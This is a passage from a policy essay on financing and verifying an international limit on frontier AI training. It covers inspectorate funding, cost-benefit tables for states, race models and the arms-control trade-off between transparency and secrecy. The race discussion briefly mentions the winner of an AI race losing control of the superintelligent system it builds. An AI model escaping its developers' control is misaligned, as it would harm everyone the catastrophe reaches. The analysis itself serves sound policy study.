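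A member loses its vote at the IAEA only when it is more than two years behind on its dues, and Carlson and Tilemann know of no other sanction. At 2026 rates, two years of unpaid US dues would come to about €220 million, half of the agency's annual budget, so a large payer can disrupt the inspectorate well before it risks its vote. South Korea's unpaid dues over the same period would be less than 5% of the annual budget, and a small payer like Fiji would owe about €26,000, which would hardly affect inspections.

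Voluntary contributions also give large payers influence, because donors can choose what to support, such as extra monitoring in Iran. Carlson and Tilemann warn that this can give funders too much say over the IAEA's priorities. The Congressional Research Service put American payments to the agency at about $200 million a year in 2021, of which only a little over half was compulsory dues. American law also requires the government to withhold its share of some IAEA projects in Cuba, but exempts safeguards there, evidently because Congress wanted inspections to continue even in a country it was trying to isolate.

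The OPCW is in similar trouble. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that the organisation was missing a quarter of its $91 million annual budget and had used up an €8 million reserve. By October the United States had paid 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year. The unpaid €13.6 million accounts for much, but not all, of the gap. The organisation's head told staff that operational activities would pause in December, and the shortage threatened work to destroy newly discovered chemical weapons in Syria.

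Washington may still value the inspections. Stricker (2026) notes in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that the State Department had identified both affected agencies as directly advancing American national security. A government can benefit from an inspectorate and still fail to fund it, especially when it objects to international organisations in general. We therefore cannot safely assume that a major power will keep funding a regime simply because it benefits.

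The danger would be greater for AI. When the United States underpays the IAEA, the agency has less money for inspections that mostly take place in other countries. If the United States underpaid an AI inspectorate, its own data centres would get fewer visits, because most of the inspections would be there. China would be in the same position on a smaller scale. A state could therefore weaken inspection of itself by paying its dues late, without violating the limits on training or announcing its withdrawal.

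A levy would make the inspectorate less dependent on a few governments' annual funding decisions. Shea proposed several such funding sources for nuclear verification, including a 1% surcharge on the cost of generating nuclear power, which he estimated would raise $700 million a year in the United States alone. The IAEA spent about $121 million on verification in 2005. The rate for a levy on AI chips could be much lower. Replacing the world's present stock would cost $510 billion, so a 0.1% charge on that amount would raise $510 million, roughly the IAEA's regular budget for a year. But governments would probably still collect the money and could refuse to hand it over.

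START avoided part of this problem because each side ran the inspections it wanted. If the United States cut spending on its inspectors, it learned less about Russia, while Russian inspectors could still visit American sites. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement for inspections between the two frontier states, with a smaller common budget for inspecting everyone else.

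## When a state gains or loses on balance

A state that bears a large share of a regime's burden can still gain on balance if it benefits enough. The argument's second premise is that the benefits spread to all states, so a frontier state can lose on balance. Whether it does depends on how much the regime reduces the danger, how much a catastrophe would harm that state, and what would have happened without an agreement.

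### The benefits

The main benefit is a lower risk of a catastrophe that would cross borders. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats the important risks from AI as threats to all of humanity, not only to the states that develop it. If the United States and China cancel a dangerous training run, people in Fiji are safer too, even if Fiji has signed and contributed nothing. Fiji therefore has a reason to free-ride, which means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it.

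Free-riding by a state without large clusters does little harm, because the regime loses only a small fee. An outsider that can train large models is a much bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused with no enforcement elsewhere, they think the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. That developer's country would be reducing the safety that the others had paused to gain.

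Assurance is evidence that a rival is not secretly pulling ahead. A government without it has to plan for the worst, perhaps by paying for an unnecessary crash programme. A regime can also provide warning time, which is how long a state has to respond effectively after learning that a rival has broken the limits. Both are worth most to states that compete at the frontier, since a small state could do little with the information.

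A follower usually gains more from assurance than a leader does. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He thinks both could want it if neither expected a small lead to last and if an emergency effort to catch up would cost more than secrecy was worth. But if a large lead could become permanent, early warning would help the follower to prevent that, and the leader would have little reason to provide it. The leader also tends to learn less. It is already ahead, so inspectors will most likely report that its rival is still behind, whereas the follower finds out whether the leader is about to move out of reach. (Assurance is still worth something to the United States, because so much of China's computing is hard to see from outside.)

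The time a leader has to detect cheating can also shrink while everyone obeys the rules. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind it, with numbers taken mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both pause, and then the follower secretly resumes. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the six-month lead because the follower makes most of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods, and it has less to absorb as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a follower that waits a year before cheating needs only 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.7. After those two years, the leader's visible lead is still six months, but its inspectors have less than half as long to discover the breach as they had at the start.

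A notice period for withdrawal would warn the remaining members of an open withdrawal, but it would not help them against a secret breach. Finke recommends four months, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. With a longer period, members might still be bound by the limits while an outsider caught up.

### Adding up costs and benefits

A state's net position is the sum of what it gains and loses in a year:

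net position = (cut in yearly catastrophe risk × loss avoided) + value of assurance − forgone gain − disclosure cost − direct cost

The loss avoided is the damage the catastrophe would do to that state. Assurance here includes warning time, and direct cost includes the national office. The formula leaves out loss of control over policy because it is so hard to quantify, so a government that cares a lot about its freedom of action would fare worse than the formula suggests.

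The table applies the formula to four invented states, with amounts in billions of dollars a year. In this example, the regime cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates for the United States, China or any other country.

| | Leader | Follower | Middle power | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100 |
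| Value of the risk cut | +100 | +80 | +20 | +1 |
| Assurance | +20 | +40 | +5 | 0 |
| Forgone gain | −130 | −60 | −10 | −0.2 |
| Disclosure cost | −20 | −25 | −2 | 0 |
| Direct cost | −5 | −4 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Net position | −35 | +31 | +12 | +0.5 |

For the leader, one percent of 10,000 is 100, and 100 + 20 − 130 − 20 − 5 = −35. The four states together gain 8.5, yet the leader loses. It receives about half of the total value of the risk cut but gives up about two-thirds of the total forgone gain. (The other three gain 43.5 between them, so they could in principle compensate it.)

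Whether the leader gains depends on how much the regime cuts the risk. The leader breaks even at a cut of 1.35 percentage points, because 1.35% of 10,000 is 135, which is what it loses on the other entries. The follower breaks even at about 0.61 points, the small state at 0.5 and the middle power at 0.4. If the cut is between 0.61 and 1.35 points, everyone gains except the leader. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so two officials in the leader's government could agree on every other entry and still disagree about joining, because one thinks the regime cuts the risk by 1 point and the other thinks 1.5.

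The example also shows why states that would gain by joining are tempted to free-ride. The small state's membership hardly affects the risk, so it would gain 1 by staying outside the regime and avoiding the burdens of membership, but only 0.5 by joining. The middle power would gain 20 outside and 12 inside, provided that its absence didn't weaken the limits. The leader can't expect the same benefit from staying out, because much of the reduction in risk comes from its own restraint.

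### What a lower risk is worth to one country

The loss avoided and the forgone gain are probably the least certain entries in the table. The leader's loss of $10 trillion is roughly a third of a year's American output, so it represents a very bad disaster that the country survives. Estimates of the value of preventing worse disasters are much larger.

Their method starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $700 less pay for a job whose risk of death is lower by one in 10,000. Together they give up $7 million, and on average one fewer of them dies. Economists call the $7 million the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use such values to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

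Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They suppose that a ten-year programme costing the United States less than $400 billion would cut the risk of such a disaster during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has three steps:

1. At least five people in nine would die in the disaster, so the programme cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
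2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The programme passes the test even though the calculation ignores benefits to foreigners and makes several cautious assumptions. With a 0.5-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic, and less cautious values for a life and the discount rate, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost. But the size of the cut is their judgement, not a measurement. The programme covers pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and it does not limit training, so only the price of a given reduction in risk carries over to an AI training regime.

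On these assumptions, a project that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Each country would still prefer the others to pay.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values an American life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. His main case assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone within about a decade. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

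Jones is uncertain about these inputs, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. The simulations give no weight to future generations. The results make a strong case that one country could rationally spend a great deal on its own safety, but they depend on whether the spending reduces the risk. The case for a training limit also depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley estimate.

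The two approaches value a one-point reduction in risk very differently. For the whole United States, the cautious figures from Shulman and Thornley come to about $6.5 trillion, while Jones's $100,000 a person comes to $33 trillion. Jones's figure is higher because it assumes that everyone would die, uses a higher value of life and is not discounted. Both sums are far larger than the $100 billion in the example. At $7 million a life, a disaster that killed five in nine Americans would cost about $1,280 trillion, and the leader would break even at a risk cut of about 0.01 points a year instead of 1.35. This result should not be taken too literally, because $1,280 trillion is more than 40 years of American output and the method is meant for small risks. It does show that the leader's loss in the example depends on the catastrophe being survivable.

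The forgone gain could grow as well, because AI capable of killing billions of people might also be able to cure their diseases. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-off chance of killing everyone. If each doubling of people's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, a risk of up to 33% is worth taking. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. But if the AI also halves death rates, even fairly cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, since dying of cancer is no better than dying because of AI. A leader that expected such cures would therefore weigh the lives AI might save against the lives it might end. A temporary limit would only delay the cures, so the forgone gain is the value lost during the delay, including the lives of people who would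 die in the meantime.

Pricing lives in money gives deaths in poorer countries a lower value, because people there can pay less for safety. The small state's loss of 100 in the table could represent the same share of its population as the leader's 10,000. The combined gain of 8.5 therefore gives more weight to rich countries and does not measure fairness.

### Compared with what?

Each entry in the net position is a difference between life under the regime and some alternative. States could use at least three baselines:

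- The world as it was before the agreement. Suppose the yearly risk was 1.5% and the regime brings it down to 0.5%. The cut is 1 point and the leader loses 35, as in the table.
- An unrestricted race. If the rivals would otherwise have cut corners and pushed the risk up to 2%, the same regime cuts it by 1.5 points. The leader then gains 15, if nothing else changes.
- A regime that others form without the state. A small state would still get most of the protection and avoid the costs. For a frontier state, this baseline may be close to an unrestricted race, because its rivals would be unlikely to hold back alone.

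A government deciding whether to join should compare joining with what would happen if it refused. Comparing it with the world before the agreement is usually a mistake, because AI development will continue during negotiations. That comparison is still tempting in domestic politics because voters can see inspectors in data centres and cancelled training runs, but not a race that never happened.

How much an agreement reduces risk depends on what the countries would do without it. In Gan's simulations, the probability of catastrophe is 80% when both countries race at full speed. It falls to 27% if both pause for 12 months while safety research continues, and to 29% if only the leader pauses. The agreement therefore lowers the risk by 53 percentage points if the countries would otherwise race, but by only 2 if the leader would have paused anyway. A joint pause can last longer, however, because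 a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would be overtaken.

These probabilities come from a scenario that assumes very dangerous AI, so they are more useful for comparison than as absolute estimates. They also depend on what happens after the pause. If the danger ends everywhere once one country has safely built the most advanced AI, a 24-month pause by both countries gives a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the other country carries on building its own, the chance is 79%. A regime that only slowed a reckless follower could delay the leader by two years and leave it with nearly all of the risk.

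### If the leader expects to win

A leader's view of the alternative depends on how it expects the race to end. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple way to calculate this in a report on chips with built-in devices that prove or enforce compliance. They set the value of an equal agreement at 1 and count both defeat and catastrophe as 0. Racing is then worth:

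value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table starts from these figures and varies the leader's expectations.

| The leader expects | Chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | 80% | 10% | 1.08 | Race |
| A tie | 50% | 10% | 0.675 | Agree |
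| To lose control of what it builds | 80% | 40% | 0.72 | Agree |

The confident leader prefers to race, but only just. It would change its mind if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%. If the chance were above 33%, racing would not be worthwhile even for a leader that was certain to win. (The report gives this last threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but its own inequality gives 1 minus that fraction.)

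The result depends heavily on the value of winning. Aarne and Petrie say it could be from 2 to 10 if states value each additional resource equally, and close to 1 if they mainly want to keep what they have. There are good reasons to expect diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them. This implies a state with a fifth would value total victory at less than 5, a limit still well above 1.5. At a value of 2, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would race unless it put the chance of catastrophe above 37.5%. The calculation also counts defeat as no better than catastrophe, which makes racing look less attractive than it would to a government that thought it could accept second place.

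States have to agree to a bargain of this kind before they know who will win. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the winner has no reason to share afterwards. A leading state that grows more confident of winning during negotiations may therefore become less willing to sign.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that this confidence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. The same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a rival facing permanent defeat might go to war and the winner might lose control of the system. They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were sure the other would, rather than a prisoner's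 dilemma, in which each would race either way.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks superintelligence would be powerful enough to decide everything but easy to control. It is less of a problem for a leader that expects large but limited advantages from AI, or that trusts its own engineers much more than its rival's. Root also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. So how large the leader believes those risks to be matters more than how game theorists classify the race.

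A leader might even have more reason to pause than a follower. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, while one that pauses to work on safety has none. Take a leader with an 80% chance of winning if both sides do the same thing. With little uncertainty about the technology and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, their formulas give these thresholds:

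- The leader would join its rival in a pause if losing control would cost at least 4% as much as a safe win is worth.
- The follower would join the leader in a pause only if losing control would cost about 3.1 times as much as a safe win is worth.
- The leader would pause while the follower raced only if the cost were about 2.9 times the value of a safe win.

The leader can easily accept a joint pause because it keeps its lead and will probably still win later, with less risk. The follower gives up its best chance to overtake. This is nearly the opposite of the invented example, in which the leader loses and the follower gains. The results differ mainly because of the assumptions about forgone gain. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause delays the leader's prize without any loss to the leader, while in the example the leader gives up 130 a year.

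Gan also assumes that a pause preserves each side's strategic position. In his illustrative figures, cooperation is worth 1.5 units more to each country than racing, with 0.9 coming from lower risk and 0.6 from not paying for the race. Neither country would spend more than that 1.5 on monitoring. Any estimate of the gain a state forgoes by pausing should likewise subtract what it would have spent on the training runs it cancels.

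Which result is more realistic depends on the rule. A freeze that kept every country at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage. A single cap, such as the ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, would let the follower match the leader's largest training runs, because the leader could no longer use its extra chips for larger ones. The leader would lose only part of its advantage, since it could still use those chips to serve more users, and better algorithms could keep its models ahead.

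### Rank as well as gain

So far, each state in the invented example has cared only about its own gains and losses. Many theorists of international relations object that states also care about who gains more, because a rival can later use its gains to threaten them. On this view, the leader might refuse a regime that would make both frontier states richer and safer, because the regime would help the follower more.

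The example can include this concern about rank. The comparison leaves out the risk of catastrophe, since a disaster that ruins both states does little for the rank of either. On the remaining entries, the leader loses 135 and the follower loses 49, so the leader loses 86 more than its rival. If the leader counts half of that difference as an additional loss, its net position drops from −35 to −78, and it needs a risk cut of 1.78 points, rather than 1.35, to break even. If the follower counts the same 43 as a gain, its net position rises from +31 to +74. Concern about rank therefore means the leader needs a larger cut in risk, but a large enough reduction in a shared danger still outweighs that concern.

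Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a variable for how much better it is to win than to lose safely. When the rivals are level and the winner takes everything, each will join a pause only if the harm from losing control would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If a safe loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold falls to 0.8. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly separates the prize from the danger. The first state to deploy an advanced system gets the prize if the system does what its makers intend, but everyone, including that state, suffers a global loss if it does not.

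The objection is therefore strongest when governments believe that second place would threaten their survival but doubt that AI itself would. The leader then places a high value on rank and a low value on reducing AI risk, so it has little reason to accept limits that help its rival. If governments believe the reverse, rank matters much less.

Concern for rank can also be a reason to sign. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Washington expected to lose that lead, a freeze would protect it, but Beijing would then have reason to object to being held permanently in second place. A single cap would appeal more to Beijing than a freeze, but less to Washington. Negotiators can change which country loses rank, but cannot improve the rank of both.

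## What rivals reveal to each other when they are inspected

Two frontier states could both expect to gain from a limit on training, even after accounting for its effect on their relative rank, and still find no way to verify it that both would accept, because inspections reveal secrets that can harm the inspected state. Between military rivals, this problem alone can rule out a deal, since one side may use what it learns to gain an advantage worth more to it than the agreement.

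### A model of inspection between rivals

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so often refuse to let rivals inspect them. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, although rivals could have negotiated the same military balance and saved a lot of the money. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't, but it is incomplete because inspections can settle that fear.

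Their model has two states. One might secretly build a new weapon, and the other wants to prevent it. They interact over many rounds:

1. The monitoring state offers a settlement of whatever the two dispute, or takes a costly action such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to invest in the weapon. This costs money and might not work.
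4. The monitoring state may then receive evidence of the investment. Its chance of doing so is better with inspectors than with intelligence alone.

Inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race, such as the location of targets or the quality of weapons that the deal does not cover. A deal therefore has to meet two conditions. Detection must be likely enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Inspections must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal, which they call the security requirement.

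A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose undetected cheating is worth 60 to the arming state, while getting caught would cost it the 40 it gains from the deal. It complies if:

chance of detection × 40 ≥ (1 − chance of detection) × 60

The chance of detection must therefore be at least 60%. Intelligence alone provides a 20% chance. Inspectors can raise that, but every extra 10 percentage points gives the monitoring state military information worth 10. The deal is worth 30 to the monitoring state, so if the chance of detection exceeds 50%, it would do better to break the deal and use the information. No level of inspection satisfies both states, even though the deal would leave them better off by 70 in total.

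| | Detection needed to deter cheating | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60% | 50% | No |
| Intelligence alone detects 40% | 60% | 70% | Yes |
| Inspections reveal half as much | 60% | 80% | Yes |
| Both states value the deal twice as much | 43% | 80% | Yes |
| Undetected cheating is worth 160 | 80% | 50% | No |

Dividing the gains differently would not help in the starting example. If the arming state handed over 10 of its 40, the monitoring state would keep the deal up to a detection rate of 60%. But the arming state would then have less to lose by getting caught, and deterring it would take a detection rate of 67%. A bigger shared benefit does help, so two governments that both believed AI could kill billions would have more room for agreement than two that expected smaller harms.

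Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspections could be as thorough as necessary. In their model, fear of cheating alone therefore does not prevent a deal. In an appendix, they let both states arm and inspect each other. The results are similar, except that the deal fails if the trade-off between transparency and security is too severe for either state. They leave out the inspectors' budget because it is usually tiny compared with the cost of arming.

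### Iraq, the naval powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations, the first between the United States and Iraq from 1990 to 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States could not rely on its own intelligence, because Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Only very intrusive inspections would have convinced the United States that the programmes were suspended.

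Those inspections would have had to include Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons and protecting him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like the palaces and the security office. American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

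The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq resisted. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without this trade-off. That is much harder to establish, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended and the United States had other reasons for wanting a different government in Baghdad.

Between the world wars, the same great powers agreed to limit some weapons and not others, which allows a cleaner comparison. They limited battleships in the Washington (1922) and London (1930) treaties without any inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any large violation. Aircraft and armies were harder to judge from outside, since a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked limits on both, as Allied supervision of Germany after 1918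 had shown.

Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low and did not want anyone to know. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of help against Germany, and inspectors would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines. A state at the frontier of AI might likewise want to hide how few of its chips work well, as much as how advanced its models are.

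During the Cold War, both superpowers discussed this trade-off. In 1951 the CIA reported that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but would expose more American secrets. In 1964 the two sides failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers, partly because the Soviet Union rejected inspections and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept them either. By SALT I in 1972, the superpowers could use satellites to count each other's launchers without permission, but they could not reliably count missiles, so the negotiators limited launchers.

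The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because mobile launchers could hide from satellites. The United States had first demanded inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. One difficulty was a Soviet factory that made both the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The two missiles had the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), and inspectors told them apart with equipment that read their neutron signatures. The United States also devised a sensor for use at the factory that would show whether a missile leaving it was the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted one. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had come to suspect that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

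Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The trade-off was present in all three, but they do not show that it caused all of that arming. The Soviet Union, for example, had another reason to refuse the 1964 freeze, which would have kept it behind in numbers.

### Where AI data centres fit

Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many other secrets the inspectors might come across. Vaynman and Volpe apply both to 24 weapon technologies:

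| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and recent space technology: agreements almost always fail |

"Dual-Use Deception" uses the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which are so widely used that inspecting them would expose other secrets. The only agreement it identifies there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Nuclear technology falls outside the dead zone because inspecting a power reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Even West Germany, which feared industrial spying, did not expect inspectors to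 expose its other forces, and it saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that it was not building a bomb.

On this account, better satellite cameras may only partly explain SALT I, because Soviet missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different.

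Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because an observer cannot tell military from civilian software without seeing inside it, and both sectors will use AI everywhere. NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, similarly argues that treaties counting and capping weapons do not suit a general-purpose technology. These are forecasts by analogy. Vaynman and Volpe's data cover weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not technologies that only support or improve weapons, which is mostly what AI does.

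A cap on all large training runs also avoids part of the problem, because inspectors need not know whether a model is for a hospital or an army. They still have to tell a large training run from permitted work on the same chips. Daley places frontier computing between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology's fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Where it falls seems to depend on what the inspectors are checking. An outsider can recognise a large data centre fairly easily, so a rule about how many chips a state may concentrate in one place falls in the same category as rules on warships and aircraft. A rule about what the chips compute is much closer to the dead zone.

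Civilian and military uses of AI computing are highly integrated, and one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A rival could use chip inventories, network traffic and utilisation records to work out how fast a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Baker and colleagues would have states declare model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, training data and usage data for verifiers to check. These are most of the things a developer would least want a competitor to have.

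States could lower the risk of exposing secrets by putting large training runs in separate buildings, away from military and intelligence work. Inspectors would then have fewer unrelated secrets to find, as at a nuclear power plant. Inspections could still expose the training method, which may be the most valuable secret.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have sometimes had to decide how much to disclose in exchange for assurance that a rival is complying. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

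In earlier test ban talks, the Soviet side argued that compulsory inspections would collect information irrelevant to the ban and amount to espionage. According to a 1963 paper for the American arms control agency, which Coe and Vaynman cite, Moscow mainly feared that access to Soviet territory might reveal targets for a strike against its forces. Its second concern was having foreign officials in the country whom it did not control and whose job was to restrict what the government could do.

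Allowing seven inspections instead of three would make a secret test more likely to be detected. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there were 20 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. They would have a 15% chance of visiting the site of a single secret test with three inspections, and a 35% chance with seven. If the violator carried out five tests that year, the chance of visiting at least one of the sites would be 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. A government that feared a single test would think even seven inspections too few, while one that worried only about a long series might accept three.

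Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and as Daley points out, neither came from a technical expert. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise on five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where verification required inspectors.

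Members of an AI training regime would have to make similar judgements about how large an undeclared run inspectors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. If inspectors found the run only after the developer had copied the finished model, the other members would learn of the violation too late to prevent it.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better technology could worsen the trade-off through a loop. A state fears what a rival could infer from its records, so it restricts them. The restriction leaves the rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which make the inspected state more afraid of spying. AI speeds up this loop because software that can find a forbidden training run in the data can also find other things there. The inspected state also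 has to consider what future software might extract from records its rival has stored.

The British and Soviet cases offer plenty of precedent for the fear of what a rival could infer from inspections. But restricting records need not leave a rival less certain if it has other evidence. The Soviet Union never accepted inspections for SALT I, so the United States monitored compliance by satellite instead.

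Whether better analysis narrows the room for agreement depends on how much it improves detection by intelligence alone and how much it adds to the value of what inspections reveal. If, in the starting example, it raised detection by intelligence alone from 20% to 30% but doubled the value of what each inspection revealed, the safe maximum would fall from 50% to 45%, which is the kind of narrowing Daley fears. If detection by intelligence alone rose to 60%, the two states would not need inspectors. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. A rival's agencies would also draw some of the same conclusions from satellite images and job advertisements without any agreement, so only the extra information from inspections counts against the regime.

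In the test ban debate, domestic opponents raised the standard of proof by pointing out that a country could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Governments can also lower the standard. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States dropped its demand for inspections at any time and place, even though it knew the Soviet Union would be able to hide some violations.

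The loop is therefore a danger, but leaders who want an agreement can interrupt it. Daley claims only that his proposals would slow it. They include joint technical tests before governments commit to positions, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for nuclear testing. That group worked for two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

### Proving compliance without showing the work

The sensor at the Soviet missile factory suggests that checks could be built to reveal only whether a state is complying. Daley calls this filterability. The inspected state should be able to confirm for itself what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they see.

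Several methods could do this for AI. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), Lucid Computing is developing software that runs in a protected area of an AI chip and answers only yes or no to questions such as whether the chip is training a model. Another company, Amodo Design, is working on the method of repeating parts of a declared workload. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a run stayed under a limit while keeping its code and data secret.

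The evidence so far covers only small parts of the problem. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he adds that this does not show a whole regime could withstand a determined state. A zero-knowledge proof protects only the exchange it covers, and only if its assumptions hold. If the chip is insecure, the proof may be worthless to the verifier, or the device may leak secrets by another route.

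Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot when there are many of them. A daily report from each of 100 clusters would produce 36,500 answers a year, from which a rival could work out when a country trains its models, how long the runs take and how often its machines fail. One answer every three months for the whole country would reveal much less, but a violator would have up to three months before the next report.

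These methods also work only where the verifier has equipment. Free Times notes that neither company's technology can find training in a hidden data centre. To rule that out, inspectors might have to enter a military base or an intelligence agency's building, where a chip that outputs only yes or no would not protect the sensitive information in the rest of the building. Inspectors faced the same problem at Saddam's palaces. Disclosure-limiting technology is therefore likely to help most at declared commercial sites, and least at the secret sites where a rival would most suspect cheating.

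A neutral inspectorate could reduce what rivals reveal to each other if it told them only whether each was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this would, in principle, remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In practice, both sides have to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence gives governments good reason to doubt that inspectors will keep those secrets.

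### Which states have most to hide

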